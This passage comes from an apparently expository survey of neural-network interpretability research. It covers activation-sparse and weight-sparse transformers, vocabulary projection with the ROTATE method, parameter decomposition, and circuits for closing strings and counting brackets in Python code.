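A stricter approach is to set all but a few activations to exactly zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this with an MLP layer that computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}} \, \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}} x))$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations at each position and sets the others to zero. The MLP doesn't rescale the activations afterward, so weak ones can't be scaled back up as they might be in SoLU.

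The researchers trained 35 small models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model has five layers and a residual stream with 256 channels. The models cover every combination of seven MLP widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, and five settings for how many of those neurons can fire at each position: 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. Most of the analysis concerns a model with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 8, or about 0.1%, can fire at each position.

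The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen neurons per model with a detection test. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron, then judged ten examples where the neuron was active and ten where it was inactive. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
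| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Extra neurons helped a little, but most of the improvement came from limiting how many can fire. A model trained in the ordinary way, with 8,192 neurons and no limit on firing, still had neurons that were hard to describe. It also reached a lower loss than the sparse model of the same width, which fits the idea that mixing concepts helps the model.

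The score of 0.866 is probably somewhat too high, because the active examples favoured strong activations. Detection also tends to overrate broad descriptions of neurons that rarely fire, and the sparse model has more of these neurons. The gap between 0.866 and 0.667 seems too large for these two biases to explain fully.

Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept for each. One fires on planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", another on loud noises, and another on the word "lesson" when a character learns one at the end of a story. Their examples include weaker activations, some of which fit the concept less clearly. A neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash in phrases like "something they had never seen before:", just before the surprise. It also fires, at about a tenth of its peak strength, on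 "that" in "One day she heard that".

The authors acknowledge that these are mostly simple patterns. A five-layer model of children's stories needs little abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world, so the study can't show whether neurons involved in these would be as easy to describe. The 35 models were also each trained only once, all with the same random seed.

### The price in neurons

The losses of the 35 models roughly follow a formula:

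$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

Here $M$ is the number of MLP neurons divided by 256. The exponent for $K$ is about 0.4 times the exponent for $M$, so cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide ($8^{0.4}$) to keep the loss the same.

That figure understates what readable neurons require, since 64 active neurons is already a tight limit. The main sparse model has eight times as many neurons as a dense model of equal loss. Korznikov and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models, which run only selected blocks of neurons, already use layers 8 to 64 times wider without a matching rise in computation. However, their own design must calculate every neuron's input before picking the top eight.

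Very wide and very sparse layers also waste neurons. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers reset neurons that had almost stopped firing, but 3.5% of the main model's neurons were still dead at the end, meaning they fired on fewer than one in a million tokens. In the model with 16,384 neurons per layer and 8 active, 22.9% were dead.

### Do the readable neurons do the work?

The neurons in this model also matter for its predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept about 95% of that probability with only 11 neurons switched on, and about 20% with those 11 switched off. Across 16 prompts, 15 needed at most 49 neurons to keep 95% of the probability, with a median of 12. For some predictions, other neurons can make up for the loss of these few. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed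 her hair and looked in the", but switching them off left 90% of the probability intact.

The sparse model can also be used to test SAEs and transcoders, because its real units are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained one of each on the third layer, whose output is a sum of eight of the neurons' writing vectors, and compared the learned features with those vectors. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's writing vector and the closest learned feature was 0.71 for the transcoder but only 0.46 for the SAE, so the SAE recovered the vectors poorly.

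### Squeezing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

The most direct evidence on mixing comes from compressing the sparse model's third layer. The researchers trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons and no firing limit to reproduce the outputs of the original 8,192-neuron layer. The copy was fairly accurate, with a normalised squared error of about 8%.

They then measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron fired. For a typical sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's links. The two figures are consistent, since there are eight sparse neurons for each dense one and 20 times 8 is 160, close to 150.

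The four strongest links of dense neuron 310, for example, are to sparse neurons that each have a short description. One fires on "own" and promotes body parts, another fires on "they" and promotes verbs, a third fires on "together" and promotes "again" or "in", and the fourth fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time. Describing the dense neuron would take a list of such descriptions, perhaps 150 items long.

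The dense neurons' weights show the same mixture. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of all the sparse neurons linked to it, counting stronger links more. These averages had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the dense neurons' real weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the links. A single weight in the dense layer is therefore partly a blend of many weights from the sparse one, so it is unlikely to have a short description.

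Sparse neurons that often fire together had more similar sets of dense neurons than those that rarely do. This differs from the simplest toy models, which tended to keep such concepts at right angles. But toy models also placed them close together when there were too few dimensions to keep them apart, and an eightfold compression leaves few dimensions.

The experiment shows that compression can turn describable neurons into mixtures, but ordinary models may not form their neurons this way. The dense layer learned to copy a layer whose concepts training had already separated, and ordinary training has no such layer to copy.

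### Limiting activity in a larger model

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar limit to models with up to 24 layers, trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The researchers limited the output of each layer except the last two, rather than the MLP neurons, keeping 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 entries. Individual entries responded to a narrower range of tokens than those in ordinary models, and the researchers could make the model write about work by amplifying a single entry.

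Performance got considerably worse. In the largest model, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64% to 33%. Guessing would get about 25%, since most of the questions have four options. Takahashi and colleagues still describe the model's accuracy on standard tests as competitive.

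## Reading and splitting a neuron by its weights

Researchers can also leave a dense model as it is and study its weights, which avoids any bias from the choice of text. Single weights in a dense model are very hard to read, so these methods work with a neuron's whole reading or writing vector, or replace the weights with learned pieces.

### The tokens a neuron promotes

A neuron's writing vector has one entry per residual channel, and so does each token's column in the model's output matrix. Multiplying the two gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

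$$z = wU$$

Here $w$ is the writing vector and $U$ is the output matrix. Suppose a model has only two residual channels and a neuron writes (1, −2). If $U$'s column for "horse" is (2, −1), its score is 4. A column of (0, 1) for "tax" gives −2, and (2, 1) for "the" gives 0. When this neuron's activation is 3, it directly adds 12 to the output score of "horse" and subtracts 6 from that of "tax". This calculation leaves out the rescaling before the output and anything later layers do.

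In 2022, Geva and colleagues used this technique, called vocabulary projection, to show that a writing vector can act as an update that promotes a small set of related tokens. Researchers also project reading vectors, but this is harder to justify because the output matrix fits the residual stream best near the end of the model. Gemma is a partial exception because it uses the same token vectors for input and output.

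### Why a few extreme scores suggest one concept

A projection contains tens or hundreds of thousands of scores, so researchers need a way to tell a clear one from a muddle. One option is kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread in a list of numbers comes from a few extreme values:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \text{average of } \left(\frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

where $\mu$ is the average score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. Suppose a vocabulary has 100 tokens, each concept covers four of them, and a neuron gives the tokens of its concepts a score of 5 and all others 0.

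| Concepts the neuron promotes | Tokens with a score of 5 | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 20.0 |
| Two | 8 | 7.6 |
| Five | 20 | 0.3 |

High kurtosis therefore suggests that a neuron promotes one concept, but it doesn't show that the promoted tokens are related. A neuron that promoted the unrelated tokens "ride", "tax", "seven" and "blue" would also have a kurtosis of 20.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the idea on neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo. This evidence is partly circular, since the neurons were already known for having clear projections. In OLMo-2-7B, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, mostly in the middle and final layers, which is better evidence that it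 reflects something learned.

### Splitting a vector into vocabulary channels

Most neurons have low kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, assumes that such a neuron's vector mixes several directions that each have high kurtosis, and searches for them one at a time:

1. Start from a random vector $h$ and use it to reflect the neuron's vector $w$:

$$R = I - \frac{2hh^\top}{\|h\|^2}, \qquad v = wR$$

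2. Project $v$ onto the vocabulary and adjust $h$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\lambda \log\left(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\right) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

3. Save $v$, and hide the tokens whose scores lie furthest from the average.
4. Repeat with a new random $h$, 50 times in all.

The operation in the first step is a Householder reflection. For example, if $h$ is (1, −1), the reflection swaps the two coordinates, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). A reflection never changes a vector's length but can point it in any direction, so adjusting $h$ searches over directions. In the loss, the first term favors high kurtosis, the second keeps $v$ close to the original vector, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

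Each saved direction is a vocabulary channel, which is different from a residual channel. Hiding tokens is essential because the search otherwise keeps finding the same direction. With hiding, the directions found after 20 rounds accounted for 78% of the length of a typical vector, compared with 19% without it. The search also has to ignore "glitch tokens" from the start, which are tokens that the model hardly saw in training. Their extreme values produce high kurtosis for no meaningful reason.

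In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the gate vector of neuron 9005 has one vocabulary channel for "until" and another for "negative". On text such as "it wasn't until 1817", the gate opens but the second reading vector gives a negative number, so the activation is negative and the neuron promotes words like "wasn't", "until" and "waiting". On text about plus and minus signs, the activation is positive and the neuron promotes "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and closing brackets. It would be hard to cover all of this in one sentence, but the vocabulary channels of a Llama neuron include instructions, loyalty, orders and submission, which "obedience" covers fairly well.

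### Do vocabulary channels match what neurons do?

A language model described each vocabulary channel from its top 50 tokens and some passages that activate it. The descriptions therefore depend on text, although ROTATE finds the channels without any.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the descriptions for faithfulness and completeness. For faithfulness, they used a version of the generated-example test from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. A description passed if 40 sentences written to fit it activated the neuron significantly more than 40 neutral sentences. For completeness, they took passages that strongly activate a neuron and found the vocabulary channel most aligned with each passage. A language model then had to pick that channel's description from a list of five.

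Both comparison methods used the 15 features of an existing SAE most aligned with the neuron's vector. One used descriptions from Neuronpedia, and the other used descriptions written the same way as those for ROTATE.

| Test | Method | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
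| | SAE, Neuronpedia descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| | SAE, new descriptions | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| | Chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness | ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| | SAE, Neuronpedia descriptions | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| | SAE, new descriptions | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| | Chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did best everywhere, but in Gemma more than half of its descriptions failed the faithfulness test. Unrelated descriptions also passed surprisingly often. Only about 5% should pass at the 5% significance level, so the generated sentences probably differ from the neutral ones in other ways that affect the neurons. The completeness test used each neuron's 1,000 strongest examples from 2 million tokens of text, so it provides little evidence about weaker activations.

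These results come from 100 random neurons in each of two layers per model, and the researchers chose layers whose vectors align well with the vocabulary. Scores were lower in Llama's early layers. Layer 8 had a faithfulness of 0.49 and a completeness of 0.36, compared with 0.71 and 0.55 in layer 18. Gemma's faithfulness was about equally low throughout.

Plain vocabulary projection did much worse. Treating the top 50 tokens of a Gemma neuron's raw projection as its first channel, the next 50 as its second, and so on gave a faithfulness of only 0.10. ROTATE finds very different tokens. The top tokens of its vocabulary channels had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the raw projection, about what randomly chosen tokens would have. Perhaps a neuron's concepts mask one another in the raw projection, or the search picks up some patterns from the vocabulary that the neuron barely uses.

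Ablation helps separate these possibilities. Removing a vocabulary channel from the gate vector brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the passages assigned to that channel, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. Some of this follows from the setup, since each passage was assigned to the channel most aligned with it. Avrahamy and colleagues also fed writing vectors back into the model and had it turn them into words. Removing a channel cut the share of that channel's tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing another channel from the same neuron raised it by 14% to 24%. The channels therefore seem to be separable parts of the vector.

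### Better descriptions, or broader ones?

The researchers described a whole neuron by merging the descriptions of 25 vocabulary channels from each reading vector, with separate summaries for positive and negative activations. They compared the results with Choi and colleagues' descriptions of the same Llama neurons and with descriptions based on both top passages and raw projections. For each comparison, they gave a language model a passage that activates the neuron and asked which description explained it better.

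Across 150 neurons in three layers, ROTATE typically won two to three times as often as the other methods. Against Choi and colleagues' descriptions, it did best on passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where it won 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the passages with the strongest activations, it roughly tied with the method that combined passages and projections. This fits the pattern that descriptions written from a neuron's strongest activations work less well for weaker ones.

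However, every passage in this comparison activated the neuron, which favours broad descriptions. A summary of 50 vocabulary channels is also likely to mention more topics than a description of 20 passages. The win rates show that ROTATE's descriptions cover more of what activates a neuron, but not that they are more accurate overall.

The method also can't find functions unrelated to particular tokens, such as tracking position or adjusting the model's confidence. It makes the list of things to describe much longer, too. With 50 vocabulary channels for each of a gated neuron's three vectors, Llama-3.1-8B would have about 69 million channels.

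### Replacing weights with learned components

ROTATE splits one neuron at a time. Parameter decomposition is more radical, because it gives up neurons and individual weights as units and rewrites a model's weight matrices as sums of simpler matrices. A small example shows why this might help:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

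The first matrix on the right responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and the second only to their difference. If one concept makes the inputs equal and another makes them opposite, each concept uses just one of the two matrices. The original weights mix these two roles. The 3 in the top left, for example, is 2 from one matrix plus 1 from the other.

The first method of this kind was attribution-based parameter decomposition, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It looks for components that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed in only small numbers on any one input. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the same three aims but uses rank-one matrices, the simplest kind of component, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains.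 Each has one reading vector and one writing vector, like a neuron without an activation function.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete, if small, language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Training works roughly as follows:

1. A second network looks at the model's activations and predicts how important each component is at each position, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential).
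2. The method weakens each component by a random amount, down to its predicted importance at most. An essential component stays at full strength, and an unneeded one can end up anywhere between full strength and zero.
3. It also searches for the combination of weakened components that does the most damage.
4. The components and predictions are adjusted to keep the model's output unchanged under all of this, while marking as few components as possible as important.

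The final decomposition used about 10,000 components, and an average of 205 were important at each position. Many seem easy to describe. For example, one is important on the word "it", and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". In a test where a language model had to spot the one unrelated passage in a group, the components did about as well as transcoder features when the researchers ignored very low importance values. But some components do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input is positive or negative.

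With only the important components switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The components therefore leave out much of what the model learned late in training.

### Rewiring "numpy" and "pandas"

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the parts that handle chosen inputs. For each of the model's weight matrices, they put everything else into one leftover matrix. In a 12-layer model, they chose just two inputs, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd".

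The method found 248 components. Some mattered for only one of the two completions, and removing them erased that completion but left predictions on other text almost unchanged. The researchers then swapped the writing vectors within each of two pairs of components. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed.

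This is good evidence that the components do what their descriptions imply, because the decomposition wasn't trained to allow such swaps and the researchers tried no pairs other than these two. But predicting "np" after "numpy" is among the simplest associations a model could memorise.

### Sparse weight decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, aim for units with few connections. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$, where most entries of both $A$ and $B$ are zero:

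$$\min_{A,B} \; \text{average of } \|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

Here $h$ is a vector of the matrix's input activations on sample text. Unit $i$ gets its input through column $i$ of $A$ and sends its output through row $i$ of $B$, so it is connected to only a few inputs and outputs.

This method needs less than 1% as much data as parameter decomposition or transcoders to reach the same accuracy. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, which left about 68% fewer nonzero weights. After they fine-tuned the remaining values, the loss was 3.44, close to the 3.45 of a model that had as many nonzero weights but was trained to be sparse from the start.

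On four standard tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, circuits built from one decomposed matrix needed fewer connections than circuits built from transcoder features. This is partly by design, because a transcoder feature normally connects to every input and output. But circuits built from two exact factorisations of the same matrix, without zeros, also needed more connections, so splitting a matrix into units isn't enough by itself to reduce the number of connections.

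A unit with few connections can still be hard to describe briefly. In an MLP's output matrix, a unit reads from neurons and writes to residual channels. If it reads from a dozen neurons that each mix many concepts, listing those neurons explains very little. Yan and colleagues looked for meanings in only six units, four of which seemed to concern numbers or quantities in a task about comparing numbers.

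### Are the components really in the model?

The same matrix can be split in many ways. The matrix in the example above also splits into its two columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the inputs are usually active one at a time, this version needs fewer components per input than the split into sum and difference. So the choice depends on the data and the method's objective as well as the weights.

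Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme failure in which someone invents a separate component for every text in the training data, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text. The result would match the model perfectly on those texts but would only be a lookup table. Their method tries to rule this out by requiring that unneeded components can be weakened in any combination without changing the model's output. A component invented for one text would fail this requirement because it would disrupt the output on others.

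There is some evidence that this works. When the researchers allowed up to eight times as many components, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their extra features. However, the requirement holds only against a weak search for harmful combinations. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 40 after 320, so supposedly unneeded components could wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is necessary, but they aren't sure how much is enough.

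Repeated runs also produce different components. When the researchers matched each component with its closest counterpart from a second run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing vectors and 0.52 for reading vectors. Untrained components scored about 0.13, while standard transcoders scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. Vigouroux and Sharkey found stronger agreement between two runs on the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts, so the decomposition may be better defined for narrow behaviours. Yan and colleagues say that their units aren't unique and can depend on the starting point, the sample text and the sparsity setting.

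A more basic doubt is whether weights are sums of separate mechanisms at all. Suppose the matrix that follows the two neurons storing the three concepts 120 degrees apart doubles both activations. Three components that each double one concept would add up to a matrix that triples everything. If they were scaled down to give the right total, each component would multiply its own concept by only 1.33. Defenders of parameter decomposition can reply that the doubling is one shared mechanism, since no change to this matrix could stop the doubling for chess alone. In that case, some components will not correspond to a single concept. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* treats it as an open empirical question whether weights are sums of separate mechanisms beyond toy networks.

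Finally, Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that if a model does the same job in several ways, a search for the fewest sufficient components may keep only some of them. This could happen with Llama's six neurons for words after "an".

### What the weights leave out

Weights determine how a model would respond to any input, but not which inputs it will receive. A vocabulary projection shows what a neuron promotes when it fires, but not how often it fires or whether later layers cancel the effect. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar distinction for their components, which can respond strongly to an input without being important for the output.

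This is why most of these methods also use text. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a decomposition on the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts alone, it reproduced the model's output on them, but removing its components badly disrupted the model's output on unrelated text. The two prompts constrained the components only in the directions those prompts use.

Yan and colleagues tested the difference by fitting one version of their method to the weights alone and another to activations on real text. With 75% fewer nonzero weights, the version fitted to the weights was closer to the original matrix (relative error of 0.37 versus 0.42). But the version fitted to activations predicted text better, because it put its limited number of connections into the directions that real text uses most.

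## Training transformers with most weights set to zero

Researchers can split a trained model's weights in many ways, and it is hard to tell which is right. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the choice by training new models in which nearly every weight is exactly zero. The remaining weights are few enough that a person can follow some of them individually. The paper came out in November 2025 and appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The team also released a Python model of this kind, whose neurons anyone can browse on Neuronpedia.

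### Why remove connections

The sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues limits how many neurons fire, but each neuron can still take input from every residual channel. Weight sparsity instead limits the connections. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in its weight-sparse models has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary model.

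Having few connections should make superposition less likely. If a concept is spread across four neurons, every later unit that uses it needs four weights to read it, instead of the one it would need if the concept had its own neuron. With 20 later units, that means 80 weights instead of 20, and the extra 60 are hard to fit within a tight limit on nonzero weights.

A short online note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, gives another reason, which is that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to ensure that units interact sparsely and without interference weights, the accidental connections that arise when concepts share neurons. This claim is probably a little too strong, because two concepts that still share a neuron also share its weights, however few there are.

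### How the training works

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers, a residual stream with 2,048 channels, and small attention heads with 16 channels each. The training text is Python code written by two versions of GPT-4. About 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary code. Training goes as follows:

1. Start with a dense model. At each step, compute an update for every weight, including those currently at zero, with AdamW, a standard optimiser that bases each update on running averages of past gradients.
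2. In each matrix, keep the entries that are largest in absolute size and set all the others to zero. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero values, so that fewer neurons go dead.
3. Lower the number of entries kept, little by little, over the first half of training. The largest and sparsest models needed 80% of training for this.
4. Train for the remaining steps at the final level. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

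Suppose only three of a matrix's nine weights can be nonzero, and they are currently 0.50, −0.30 and 0.02. One update might change these to 0.49, −0.31 and 0.01 and move one of the zeros to 0.015. The three largest in magnitude are now 0.49, −0.31 and 0.015, so the 0.01 is set to zero and one connection replaces another. A weight outside the top three returns to zero after every step, so it can enter the top three only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than one of them.

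This may partly explain why the gradual tightening helped so much, since many connections can be trained before most are set to zero. The tightening helped only when the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, also grew as the model became sparser. Gao and colleagues made the learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of nonzero weights, so cutting $N$ by a factor of 100 makes it ten times as large. They also tried a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights instead of a hard cut, but it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

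The models also have mild activation sparsity. At several points in each layer, they keep only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. This made circuits smaller for a given loss, but keeping even fewer activations made the trade-off worse.

One part of the model stays dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. It adds to the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each has an obvious description, such as "how much `import` raises the score of `os`", and the sparse weights don't have to store such pairs.

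### Twenty tasks and a search for circuits

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code. In most of them, the model has to choose between two ways to continue.

| Task | Choice | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | `')` or `")` | The quotation mark that opened the string |
| Counting brackets | `]` or `]]` | Whether the list is inside another list |
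| Type of a variable | `.add` or `+=` | Whether the variable is a set or a string |
| Kind of loop | `in` or `:` | Whether the line began with `for` or `while` |
| Opening a file | `'r'` or `'w'` | Whether the file's name suggests reading or writing |

For each task, they pruned the model to find a small part that could do the task alone. The search works on nodes. A node can be a neuron, one channel of an attention head's internal calculations, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Every node has a switch, controlled by a number between −1 and 1, and a positive number means on. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training text. The search adjusts these numbers to minimise

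$$\text{task loss} + c \times (\text{number of nodes switched on})$$

where $c$ sets how much the search favours small circuits. A switch jumps between off and on, so it has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore calculated gradients as if the switch were a smooth curve. They repeated the search up to 256 times for each model and task with different settings, then kept just enough nodes to reach a fixed task loss.

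The circuit consists of the remaining nodes and the nonzero weights that connect them, which are its edges. At equal loss on ordinary code, circuits in weight-sparse models had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models.

Part of this gap arises because the study measures size by counting edges. In a dense model, ten nodes that feed directly into ten others have 100 edges between them, because nearly every weight is nonzero. In a sparse model, the same number of nodes might have 15 edges. The comparison is still useful, since anyone trying to understand the dense circuit has to account for all 100 edges. But it doesn't mean the sparse model uses one sixteenth as many neurons, or that each of its neurons is 16 times as easy to describe.

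A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task without the rest of the model. Pruning ensures this for the chosen level of loss, but the researchers make it easier to achieve by rescaling and shifting the circuit's final scores after pruning, and they say it's unclear whether this is principled. A circuit is necessary if the model fails without it. When the researchers switched off only the circuit's nodes, the model's performance on the task collapsed. Both tests concern whole circuits. A replication of the main results, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that circuits found this way can misrepresent how the full model computes its answers.

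### Closing a string

The clearest circuit closes strings. Python accepts both `'hello'` and `"hello"`, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The pruned circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, with four main components:

- The *quote detector*, a neuron in the first layer, fires on both `("` and `('`.
- The *quote type classifier*, another neuron in the first layer, is positive on `("` and negative on `('`.
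- A *query-key channel* in a head in layer 10 finds the opening quotation mark.
- A *value channel* in the same head copies its type.

An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can look back to. It scores each of these positions by taking the dot product of the query and that position's key. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 and outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

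In this circuit, the key comes from the quote detector and the query is nearly constant. As a made-up example, suppose that the query is 2 and that the key is 4 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 20 other positions. The scores are 8 and 0, so the quotation mark's share is

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 20 \cdot e^0} \approx 0.993$$

The head's output is therefore almost exactly the value at the quotation mark, and that value comes from the type classifier. The head writes it to a residual channel, and the final matrix turns it into a higher score for the matching quotation mark.

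Here the weights are as easy to describe as the neurons. For instance, the weight that feeds the detector's signal into an attention head's key makes the head attend to quotation marks, and the weight that feeds the classifier's signal into the value makes the head copy their type.

These descriptions hold on the string task, but only some of the circuit's parts keep a single meaning on other code. For example, across the training text, the channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this channel as an especially clear example.

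They also tested whether the query is constant. Fixing it at one value for all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. Describing the query as constant is therefore a good approximation, but its small variations account for about 18% of the head's contribution.

The four components have 41 edges in the full model, and the circuit uses only 9. The other 32 may serve other tasks or do very little. A complete description of the four components would have to cover all 41 edges. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later tried to describe individual weights in a model of this kind without starting from a task.

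### Counting brackets

Other circuits are much less tidy. To choose between `]` and `]]`, the model has to know whether it is inside a nested list. It works this out in three steps:

1. A value channel marks each open bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to everything so far, so its output is the average of these marks. It writes this average to residual channel 1249, which serves as a measure of nesting depth.
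3. A head in layer 4 compares the depth with a threshold. If the depth is high enough, it writes to channel 1079, which makes `]]` more likely.

The threshold comes from an extra constant $s$ that the head learns. With query $q$ and keys $k_i$, position $j$ receives the share

$$\frac{e^{q k_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_i e^{q k_i}}$$

The query carries the depth. When the depth is small, the constant takes up most of the total and the head outputs almost nothing, but as the depth grows, the other positions come to take up most of the total. For example, with one position, a key of 30 and a constant of 4.5, that position's share rises from 18% at a depth of 0.1 to 82% at a depth of 0.2.

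This description predicts particular mistakes, because an average isn't a count. Suppose the threshold lies at 0.15.

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |

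The numbers are made up, but Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the unpruned model. Long nested lists made it close one bracket too few, and these errors tracked the value of channel 1249. A comment with an unmatched bracket made it close one too many. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues used the description to predict where the model would fail, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing examples.

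The parts are harder to describe than the algorithm. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, about 47 each, while the string circuit's four components have about 10 each. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which add 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task.

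They left these parts out because they seemed to repeat or amplify existing signals. To check, they replaced the layer 3 contribution to channel 1249 with a scaled copy of the layer 2 contribution. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the layer 3 contribution, so the scaled copy accounts for a little over 80% of the layer 3 contribution's effect. The researchers warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely, so they limited it to parts that looked redundant.

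A third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, falls between the two. When the code contains `current = set()`, one head copies the name `current` onto the `set()` token. When `current` appears again, another head uses the name to find that token and copies the type back. The circuit uses seven attention channels with 100 edges. Gao and colleagues call circuits like this one partially interpretable because the two-step account predicts what the model does, but the channels don't each stand for one clear concept.

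### Ability against circuit size

Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss on ordinary code. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves this trade-off, because the model has more neurons to spread its concepts over and more possible connections to choose from. OpenAI takes this as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable.

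Gao and colleagues report that it has so far been hard to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so circuits may grow as a model learns more about code.

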